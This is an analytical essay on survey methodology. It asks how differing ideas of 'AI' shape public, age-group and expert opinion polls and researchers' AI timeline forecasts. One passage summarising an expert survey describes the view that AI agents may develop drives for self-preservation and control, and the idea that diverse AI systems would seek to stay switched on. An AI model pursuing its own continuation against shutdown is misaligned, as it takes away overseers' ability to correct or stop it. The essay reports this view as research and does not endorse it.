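Now suppose *τ* is 2 for everyone, but *λ* is 1 for older people and 0.5 for younger people. Perhaps more of the younger people are thinking of playlists and spell checkers, so their answers reflect less of their worry. If everyone's worry rises by one unit, the older group's average rises by one point and the younger group's by half a point. Worry would seem to have risen twice as fast among older people.

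A single question can't reveal either problem, because a high average could come from a high *τ* or from a lot of worry. Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same attitude and test them in stages. They check that the same questions go together in each group (configural invariance), then that the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then that the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance), which is required for comparing group averages. At each stage they force more of the model to be the same in both groups and see how much worse it fits the data. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that an index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, should fall by no more than 0.01.

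### A gap without a disagreement

Two age groups can report different levels of concern about AI only because they picture different things. Suppose that, at any age, 30% of people who picture a chatbot are concerned about AI, and 70% of people who picture a film robot are. If 40% of older people picture a chatbot and 60% a robot, then 54% of older people are concerned (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70). If 80% of younger people picture a chatbot and 20% a robot, then 38% of younger people are concerned (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70). A newspaper would report a 16-point generation gap, although the two groups have the same views of chatbots and of robots.

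With the shares *w_k* and *p_k* from the topline formula, one can split any gap between groups A and B into a part due to referents (*R*) and a part due to opinion (*O*):

*P_A* − *P_B* = *R* + *O*

*R* = Σ (*w_kA* − *w_kB*) × (*p_kA* + *p_kB*) / 2

*O* = Σ (*p_kA* − *p_kB*) × (*w_kA* + *w_kB*) / 2

In the example, *R* is −0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 16 points and *O* is zero.

The same arithmetic can hide a disagreement. Suppose the referents stay the same, but the young are more worried about both machines, with 46% concerned among those who picture a chatbot and 86% among those who picture a robot. Their topline is now 0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 86 = 54%, the same as for the old. *R* is still 16 points, but *O* is −16, so the two cancel and a poll would show no difference between age groups that disagree about both machines.

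To calculate *R* and *O*, a pollster has to know what each group pictured and how concerned people with each picture were. Pew Research Center's list of first associations has no breakdown by age. In YouGov's 2023 poll, people aged 45 and over were the most likely to pick robotics. This suggests how older and younger people differ in what they mean by "AI", but not how much the difference affects their concern.

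### Tests of attitude scales

Researchers have tested several AI questionnaires for invariance, though the tests described here compare sexes or fields of study rather than ages. Arees and colleagues confirmed invariance between men and women for their Spanish scale. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* reports the same comparison among Peruvian nurses, where making the intercepts equal lowered the fit index by only 0.005. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested a Chinese scale by gender and academic discipline on 920 undergraduates, a group too close in age to show much about age differences.

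An invariance test by age can catch a word that older people read differently in one question, but it might miss a word that they read differently in every question. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) points out that two widely used scales consist of very general statements about no particular kind of AI. If older people picture robots throughout such a questionnaire, all their answers may shift together, roughly in line with the loadings. In the model, this shift would look the same as a higher *η*, so the scale would pass the test and the researchers would conclude that older people are more worried.

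*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) comes closer to testing invariance across referents. Its researchers randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to rate AI in lending, hiring or medicine, from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening). They could hold the loadings equal across the three uses but had to let one intercept differ. They call this partial scalar invariance, which usually still allows cautious comparison of averages based on the other questions.

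The average scores varied widely with the kind of AI. AI that detects diseases scored 1.84, AI that detects how likely a borrower is to default scored 3.04, and AI that decides on a medical treatment scored 4.02. The sample was unusually well educated, so the exact figures may not hold for Germans in general. But if answers vary this much with the kind of AI, even a modest difference between age groups in what they picture could produce a noticeable gap in their answers.

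### Age in Pew's polls

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group that is more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
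| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Both changes are too large to attribute to chance. In 2023 concern increased steadily with age, but by 2026 it no longer did.

Adults under 30 and the oldest group are roughly level on concern, but other questions produce different age patterns. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, adults under 30 were the most negative about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. In that group, 48% expected the impact to be negative, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was nearly the same at every age, between 61% and 65%.

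If all three answers depended on one attitude and each question worked the same way at every age, the more worried age group should score higher on all three, although the size of the gap could vary with how strongly each answer depends on that attitude. The mixed results suggest that the questions measure different attitudes, or that some of them work differently at different ages.

One likely cause is the answer options. In February, 21% of people 65 and over said they were not sure about AI's impact on society, compared with 8% of those under 30. The question about concern has no "not sure" option online, so unsure people have to choose one of the three answers or skip it. If we exclude the unsure from the February results, about 52% of people under 30 and 44% of people 65 and over were negative, which cuts the gap from 13 points to 8. The two middle age groups also come to about 44%,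 so only the under-30s stand out among people with a view.

### Age, generation and use

An age gap can come from people's stage of life, the experiences of their generation, or how much they use AI. These causes are hard to separate. A single poll can't distinguish the effect of being young from the effect of having been born recently, because age is the current year minus the year of birth.

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were concerned rose by 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026. In those 22 months, only about 15% of the group turned 30 and were replaced by people turning 18. Even if everyone who left had been unconcerned and everyone who joined was concerned, this turnover could have raised the share by only about 15 points. In practice, it could explain very little of the rise, so most of the rise must come from a change in how the same generation answers.

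Over longer periods, the people in an age group change. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people under 38 were the most supportive of AI. According to *Appendix C*, support was 0.16 standard deviations lower among people aged 38 to 53 than in this youngest group, and 0.18 lower among those aged 54 to 72, after adjusting for sex, education, income and other characteristics. The estimate for people 73 and over was similar but too uncertain to rule out zero. Most of the youngest group are now in their thirties and forties, and many of today's wary under-30s were children in 2018, so the two surveys can't show that young supporters of AI turned against it.

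The same regressions suggest that age groups may differ partly because they picture different things under "AI". When Zhang and Dafoe described high-level machine intelligence instead of asking about AI, no older group differed clearly from the youngest, as one would expect if the description gave people of different ages something more similar to think about. But Zhang and Dafoe had also defined AI before asking about it, which must have limited what respondents pictured to some extent. The age groups may also really feel differently about the two technologies. Among people who supported AI equally, those 73 and over supported high-level machine intelligence 0.22 standard deviations more than the youngest did, perhaps because most of them no longer worked and so couldn't lose a job to it.

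When the question named a specific problem, older people were more worried than younger people. On a scale from 0 to 3, people aged 54 to 72 rated bias in AI hiring systems 0.35 points more important than people under 38 did, and people 73 and over rated it 0.44 points more important. Different ideas of AI are less likely to explain this gap, because the question spelled out the problem. But older people may consider almost any public issue more important, which would be a difference in *τ* and have little to do with AI.

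Use of AI doesn't explain much of the recent pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots almost as much as those under 30 (61% and 66%), and are about as likely to use them every day (34% and 31%). Yet 39% of them expect AI to affect society negatively, 9 points fewer than among the under-30s. Changes in use also don't match changes in concern. From 2024 to 2026, chatbot use rose by 11 points among the under-30s and 17 points among people aged 50 to 64, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over the same period, concern rose by 16 points among the under-30s and fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64.

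Different meanings of "AI" are also less likely to explain the gap between these two younger groups, because their chatbot use is similar and people who use the same tools every day probably picture much the same thing when they read the term. The comparison with people over 65 is less clear, because most of them don't use chatbots and nobody has published what these nonusers picture. Evidence on trust conflicts, so it doesn't settle the matter. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that younger Americans were more likely to trust AI, while the study of metaphors found more trust among older participants, though few of them were elderly.

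### From 38% to 52%

The largest change in Pew's series is the 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so what respondents meant by "AI" may have changed along with their opinions.

Pew asked the question in the same words both times, so wording isn't the cause. The 2021 version had a different opening sentence, about speech and pictures, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which should have discouraged people from thinking of robots. Concern was 37% with that wording and 38% a year later without it. Either the change of wording hardly mattered, or its effect happened to cancel out a real change in opinion.

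The context of the question about concern also changed between 2025 and 2026. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), it came right after a question that included a one-sentence definition of AI. Pew dropped that definition in 2026, and its June 2026 questionnaire put the question about concern first. Overall concern rose by 2 points between the two surveys, but it rose by 8 points among the under-30s and fell by 5 among people aged 50 to 64. It is hard to see why removing the definition would move these groups in opposite directions unless they had understood it very differently.

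The decomposition works for years as well as for age groups, and it shows roughly how much the meaning of "AI" would have had to change. With the invented figures from before, concern is 40 points higher among people who picture robots. To raise the topline by 14 points without any change of opinion, 14 / 40 = 35% of respondents would have had to switch from picturing chatbots to picturing robots, which is a large shift for eight months.

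ChatGPT presumably led people to think more about chatbots when asked about AI. If they had previously thought of robots from films, and found those more alarming, this change should have lowered concern, so opinion must have worsened by more than the measured 14 points. If they had previously thought of something more harmless than chatbots, such as film recommendations or translation tools, the change could have raised concern, and opinion could have worsened by less than 14 points. The open letter of March 2023, in which academics and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, may also have led some people to think of future machines.

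Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Even in 2024, only 12% of the oldest group had tried a chatbot, compared with 55% of young adults, so first-hand experience can't have been the main cause of the rise. News coverage is a more likely cause, but it could have changed people's opinions, their picture of AI, or both.

### A Swiss survey with a fixed definition

Surveys can hold the meaning of "AI" steady with a definition primer, a short explanation of the term that respondents read before the questions. Baumann, Urman and colleagues used one in Switzerland for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023, and weighted both samples to match the adult population.

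Their primer described AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition. It also told people to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Respondents then rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including detecting fake news, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner.

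Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted a human to decide with no AI involved rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell clearly for most of the decisions (the paper reports four in one place and five in another). Since everybody had read the same definition and rated the same decisions, this looks like a change of opinion.

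Baumann and colleagues are more cautious. They can't be certain that the primer gave all participants the same idea of AI, and suggest that some may have imagined a more autonomous, general intelligence despite the instructions. They accept that the drop may partly reflect a change in what the public understands by "AI". They also worry that calling superhuman systems "unrealistic" made people reluctant to express fears about them.

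The primer's wording allowed the meaning of "AI" to change between surveys. Respondents were told to consider "those AI systems that are in use today and their obvious further developments". That did not include ChatGPT in early 2022, but it did by the summer of 2023, when 45% of the sample had tried it. Someone who in 2022 imagined a hospital's statistical software making a diagnosis could have followed the same instructions a year later and imagined a chatbot that invents facts.

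The questions before the primer also changed. In 2022 people rated their understanding of terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". In 2023 the researchers dropped these items and asked how familiar people were with ChatGPT. They describe this question together with those on digital skills, which came before the primer, so it probably came before the primer too. If so, many respondents had just been reminded of ChatGPT when they began reading about Siri and self-driving cars.

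The survey's results by age resemble Pew's in one respect. In 2022, people aged 40 to 64 found AI decisions less acceptable than people under 40 did, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. In 2023 the difference was only 0.05 and could easily have been due to chance. The change in the gap could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.14), so it isn't strong evidence that younger people had become as skeptical as the older group. People 65 and over didn't differ clearly from the youngest group in either year.

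### Changed meaning or changed opinion

Most of the rise in concern since 2022 probably reflects a real change of opinion. The Swiss survey found a similar shift, even though its primer and list of decisions gave people less freedom to choose what to think about. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that Americans also felt more threatened by AI in spring 2023 than in late 2021. Most of that survey's questions referred to "robots/AIs" in both years, which should have limited any drift toward thinking of chatbots.

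Narrower questions show the same trend among young adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that they have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI in health and medicine will do for patients. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among people 65 and over it rose only from 58% to 63%. It would be odd if a change only in what young people mean by "AI" had made them more pessimistic about healthcare, jobs and daily life at once, though they may have pictured different machines taking jobs in each year.

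None of this shows that meanings stayed the same. The metaphors people chose for AI changed considerably between 2023 and 2024, and no survey begun before ChatGPT has tracked both what people picture when they hear "AI" and how concerned they are. *R* and *O* therefore cannot be estimated for the rise in 2023.

*R* is not always an error. Pew asks about the increased use of AI "in daily life", and the AI in people's daily lives has changed. Someone who thought of Siri in 2022 and thinks of ChatGPT in 2026 has read the question correctly both times. If chatbots worry that person more than Siri did, the rise in concern is genuine, even though their opinion of each may not have changed. It would be a mistake to read the trend as a change of opinion about one unchanging technology. Older people who rarely come across chatbots, and answer about the automated phone lines they do come across, have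 also read the question correctly.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can partly correct for differences in how groups use an answer scale. Respondents first rate their own concern, then rate the concern of a few invented people in descriptions called anchoring vignettes, which are worded the same for everyone. One might describe Maria, who sometimes wonders whether AI will change her job but seldom thinks about it for long.

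Suppose that Ann and Bob both call themselves "somewhat concerned", but Ann calls Maria "not too concerned" and Bob calls her "somewhat concerned". Ann has rated herself as more worried than Maria, and Bob has rated himself as equally worried, so Ann is probably more worried than Bob. With three invented people, a respondent can fall in one of seven positions, from below the least worried person to above the most worried, and researchers can compare these positions instead of the raw answers.

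In the equation, Maria's *η* is the same whoever rates her. If older people on average rate her as more concerned than younger people do, the difference must come from *τ* or *λ*. This reasoning holds only if people judge Maria by the same standard they use for themselves, and all understand her description in the same way. The second condition may fail when the description contains the word "AI", since Bob may imagine Maria worrying about a robot while Ann imagines her worrying about ChatGPT. Naming a chatbot in the description would settle what Maria is worried about, but researchers still wouldn't know what Bob had in mind when he rated his own concern.

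A pollster who wants to correct for differences in what respondents mean by "AI" could describe machines instead of people, such as a chatbot that drafts emails, a program that decides who gets a loan, and a future system that does every job better than a person. After answering the usual question about AI, respondents would choose the description closest to what they had been picturing. The pollster could then combine these choices with the original answers to calculate *w_k* and *p_k* for every age group, and from those *R* and *O*.

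It would be a mistake, though, to adjust people's answers by how dangerous they rate each machine, as one does with their ratings of Maria. People can roughly agree on how worried Maria is, but they disagree about how dangerous a loan program is, and adjusting for that disagreement would remove the opinions the poll was meant to measure. Comparisons between years would also need descriptions whose meaning stays the same. "An advanced chatbot" suggested something much weaker in 2022 than it does now, so the descriptions would have to state what each machine can do.

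## Whether experts and the public answer about the same thing

Experts and the public may also mean different things by "AI", and their answers differ far more than those of younger and older people. In 2024 Pew Research Center asked AI experts and US adults many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. 15% of the experts and 43% of the public thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally.

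Pew counted people as experts if their work or research showed expertise in AI or a related field. It listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, emailed those who seemed to live in the United States, and surveyed 1,013 who confirmed that they lived there and that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so an "expert" didn't have to build AI systems. Pew weighted the responses of 5,410 members of the public to match the population. It couldn't do the same for the experts because no reliable figures exist on who works in the field, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

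Experts and the public read almost the same questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2025) shows that a random half of each group rated AI's impact on "how people do their jobs", from very positive to very negative. But only the public's survey began with Pew's sentence about AI learning human tasks. The experts got no definition, just a screening question that mentioned machine learning. Pew's sentence could have made the public think of machines replacing people, though overall concern hardly changed when Pew dropped it in 2026.

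Pew also words its questions for a general audience. Its researcher Eileen Yam told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that she keeps jargon out of them. The experts therefore had to answer about "AI" as a whole, without the distinctions they would make at work.

### Rival explanations for the gap

The experts and the public may have had different referents. Over 20 years, an expert might expect software that speeds up research, while someone else imagines a robot in a warehouse. But this would have to be an extreme difference to explain the whole gap on jobs. Suppose that experts and the public have identical views of each kind of AI, and that there are two kinds, which differ in popularity by 54 points, as in the earlier invented poll. To produce a gap of 50 points, the share of experts picturing the more popular kind would have to exceed the public's share by

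50 / 54 ≈ 93 points,

so nearly all the experts would have to picture one kind and nearly all the public the other.

Respondents may also have read the phrase "how people do their jobs" differently. An expert may take it to mean the tools people use, while someone worried about redundancy may take it to include whether they have a job at all. Among the experts, 73% expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, yet 39% expected fewer jobs, so some must have expected both. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs. Such a difference in reading would fit what Second Raven suggested about its own respondents, that people who picture the same AI can weigh different effects.

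Experts also know more about what AI can do. They were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), but the two groups largely agreed about cashiers. The experts may know more about self-driving trucks, or may think of trucks more readily when asked about AI. Knowing more doesn't always make people less worried, though. The experts were about as concerned as the public about bias in AI's decisions (55% each) and about people getting inaccurate information from it (70% against 66%).

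Interests probably matter most for the question about personal harm. An AI researcher may expect a good salary from the same technology that a translator expects to end her career, and both could be right because they are answering about different people. Interests may influence more general judgments too. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups probably don't differ that much in what they know or in what they mean by "AI", though the gap could also arise because people who distrust companies prefer to work at universities.

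Such selection could affect the whole comparison. People who like AI are more likely to choose a career in it, and enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The experts were also mostly men. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public, 17% of whom expected a positive impact, would have been 33 points instead of 39. The balance of men and women therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and Pew's data can't show how much other kinds of selection contribute.

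Uncertainty among the public is the easiest explanation to check. A third of US adults weren't sure whether AI would harm or benefit them, compared with at most 9% of experts. If we exclude the unsure, 64% of the public and 16% of the experts expected harm, so the gap grows from 28 points to 48. Even if every unsure expert had chosen "harm" and every unsure member of the public had chosen "benefit", 43% of the public would have expected harm, compared with 24% of the experts. Uncertainty matters more for the figures on jobs. The 77% of the public who didn't expect a positive effect include people who weren't sure and people who expected equally positive and negative effects, so not all of them are pessimists.

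### What AI researchers call AI

The main evidence that specialists use the word "AI" differently comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020). In 2019 they showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI. The share who agreed at least somewhat was 93% for Siri, 80% for automated license plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and 0% for binoculars. The researchers agreed fairly well about every technology except the Roomba.

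Other people seem to define AI more narrowly. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans, only 63% of those asked which applications use AI chose virtual assistants such as Siri. The 30-point gap is only a rough guide, because the questions differed and Krafft and colleagues showed pictures. Krafft and colleagues also cite earlier research in which city employees didn't regard license plate readers or photo comparison software as AI, although most of the researchers did.

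Krafft and colleagues also compared how researchers and policy documents define AI. They distinguished definitions that compare machines to people from "ideal" ones, which describe machines that reason correctly or achieve their goals, whether or not they do it as a person would. Of the 18 researchers who wrote a definition, 72% gave an ideal one, while 57% of the definitions in policy documents from governments, companies and other organizations compared AI to people. With so few researchers, that difference could be due to chance, but in a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers also preferred an ideal definition when given four examples, and about a third preferred a comparison with people. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents gave recommendations about AI without defining it.

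Krafft and colleagues argue that human-like definitions fit hypothetical future machines better than systems already in use, and so may lead policymakers to worry too much about the future. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. In their first survey, 83% of researchers agreed that discrimination was relevant to AI research and development, 82% that economic inequality was, and 42% that a threat to humanity's existence was. They didn't ask about these issues in the second survey, where everyone chose a definition, so we can't tell from it whether researchers who define AI by comparison with people worry more about extinction.

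Many of the researchers Krafft and colleagues surveyed linked photo comparison software and Siri to discrimination, so counting ordinary systems like these as AI may not explain why experts are more positive than the public. The survey can't settle the question, because it included no members of the public and an issue can be relevant without being likely or severe.

### Tools and agents

Experts may disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

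The two camps may be two ends of a scale. Field infers the camps from correlations between answers, and such correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views.

It is also unclear whether the experts disagreed about the same kind of AI or had different kinds in mind. Field told all respondents that artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But several of the statements that separate the camps don't mention AGI. One is "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which someone could accept for a chatbot and reject for AGI. One respondent complained that people wrongly assume warnings of catastrophe are only about large language models.

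The experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. One concept Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Familiarity with the concept correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

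Safety researchers may account for much of this weak link. They were far more worried than the others, and most came from a fellowship on AI safety in which Field also took part. All their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. Seven very worried people who know the concept well could produce most of a correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. The experts' views barely changed after they read a short text, which for most of them was a warning about advanced technology. This is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion that some skepticism stems from not knowing the research, because they read just one short text.

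Field's result also makes Pew's gap harder to explain by knowledge alone. In Pew's survey, people who know more about AI are less worried, while in Field's, people who know more about AI *safety* are more worried. Worry seems to depend on what people know about as well as how much they know.

### Giving both groups the same description

If different meanings caused the gap, it should shrink when both groups get the same clear description. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Both groups read that subjective experience means having perceptions and feelings from one's own perspective. They then said which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled person. Three kinds of task appeared in two versions, one about commercial success and one about depth or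 emotional effect. The table gives the share who thought each task requires subjective experience.

| Task | AI researchers | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a best-selling novel | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 34% | 56% | 22 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 13% | 24% | 11 |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions | 27% | 46% | 19 |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% | 8 |
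| Make a film that deeply moves the viewer | 30% | 51% | 21 |

The gap roughly doubles in each pair. A question about AI "writing books" could therefore make experts and the public seem close together or far apart, depending on which kind of book respondents had in mind. However, the pairs don't test wording alone, because a best-seller and a profound book are different achievements. Gaps in percentages also tend to be larger near 50% than near zero, which accounts for some of the widening.

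The same survey contains rare evidence on what words mean to both groups. It randomly gave each person the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which of eight capacities are required for it. The share of researchers who chose subjective experience depended strongly on the word, but the word made no clear difference among the public, so the two groups probably don't use these words in quite the same way.

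After everyone had read the definition of subjective experience, the public and the researchers gave the same median year, 2050, by which an AI system is as likely as not to have it. Even with this shared definition, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers, and 59% of the public thought they would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of the researchers. The groups may still have pictured different systems, because only the public saw the question that included the survey's definition of "AI".

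Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about 71 specific statements, such as "AI creates many jobs". They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random. On average, the experts rated risk about 0.4 steps lower and benefit about 0.5 steps higher on six-point scales. These differences are modest, but the study asked different questions from Pew's in a different country, so it can't show that specific statements would shrink Pew's gap.

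Experts and the public ranked the statements very similarly from good to bad (a correlation of 0.86), which would be surprising if they had understood them very differently. Still, many of the statements don't specify a technology. "AI makes society lazy", for example, could be about chatbots or household robots. The statement about AI driving cars independently does specify one. Both groups thought self-driving likely within ten years, but the public rated its risk more than a full step higher than the experts did. This gap suggests that experts and the public can disagree substantially about the same technology, though its size is uncertain because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

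Experts and the public also seem to weigh risks differently. When Brauner and colleagues used perceived risk and benefit to predict people's overall judgment of AI, a given increase in perceived risk lowered the public's judgment nearly twice as much as the experts'. Two people can therefore agree on what AI is and how risky it is, and still disagree about whether it is good. The survey didn't cover motives, so it can't show whether this difference comes from knowledge, interests or selection. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, which may have changed the meaning of some statements.

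### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured, among both experts and the public, what "AI" brings to mind and how risky people think it is. Without such a study, nobody can calculate how much of the gap Pew found between the two groups comes from picturing different things and how much comes from differing opinions. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) comes close. It collected definitions of AI, hopes and fears from members of the US public, and compared their views with those of AI influencers. But its four groups of definitions describe only the public, so they can't show whether the influencers meant something else by "AI".

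Much of Pew's gap is likely a real difference of opinion, given the self-driving result and the disagreements that persisted under a shared definition. Different meanings of "AI" probably also widen or narrow the gap, but it is unclear which. Experts may think of more everyday software than the public does, which could reassure them, but also of more powerful future machines, which could alarm them.

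Pew could find out fairly cheaply by asking both groups what they pictured when they answered the jobs question, and whether they were thinking of how people work or of who keeps a job. That would yield *R* and *O*, but *O* would still combine knowledge, interests and selection. To isolate selection, researchers could survey students before they choose a field and again some years later. If those who went into AI were already much more positive than their classmates, their training and salaries can't fully explain the difference.

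## How definitions change experts' forecasts

Changing a definition can also shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the results of its October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers said when they expected AI to reach various milestones and how badly it might turn out.

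These forecasts are now out of date. The main one moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and three years have passed since. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, described its results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The 2023 survey is still useful for studying the effects of wording, because randomly assigned groups of researchers answered different versions of several questions.

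### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups received instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

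Each researcher gave three forecasts, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. On the averaged curves, the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% by 2047, and the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches 50% by 2116.

This gap of 69 years is hard to justify. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also do a surgeon's job better. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. FAOL could arrive sooner, because some tasks, such as bringing up one's own children, belong to no occupation, and because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built".

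The researchers' answers showed the opposite pattern at every point. The table shows their median answers before any curve-fitting, taken from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
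| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap has also appeared in every edition that asked both questions. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give dates of 2061 for HLMI and 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The trend depends on the wording too, since the HLMI date moved one year earlier between the two surveys while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The average curve for FAOL rises so slowly that a small change in researchers' probabilities can shift its 50% date by decades.

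### Why the dates are so far apart

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. The two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation", so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either word.

Only the question about HLMI told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers forecasting FAOL could allow for a world war or a collapse in research funding. But this can explain only part of the gap. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, the chance of avoiding a disruption that prevents automation would have to be

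12.3 / 34.7 ≈ 35%,

which means that researchers saw a 65% chance of such a disruption within 20 years. It is hard to believe that they were so gloomy.

The questions respondents answered before forecasting FAOL may matter more. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, followed by the sciences and health care. FAOL can't arrive before the hardest occupation is automatable, and these respondents had just thought about a hard one. Those forecasting HLMI had no such reminder and may have had more typical tasks in mind. If this is the main reason for the gap, the later FAOL date could well be the more carefully considered one.

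Respondents may also have read the key words differently. From their experience testing questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Someone who works at a computer all day could easily read "every task" as every computer task, but would have to think of robots when considering occupations such as plumbing and nursing.

Others may have estimated when workers would actually be replaced, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, departs from the survey's definition in the same way, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Adamczewski also found that researchers' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while opinion on HLMI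 did not split so sharply. The two clusters could mean that some people were forecasting feasibility and others adoption, or that everyone understood the question but disagreed strongly about the technology.

If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be the same event, the gap is a framing effect. If "task" made one group think of software and "occupation" made the other think of robots, the two groups were forecasting different things. AI Impacts could learn more by giving both groups the same assumption and the same preceding questions, then asking what kind of machine they had imagined.

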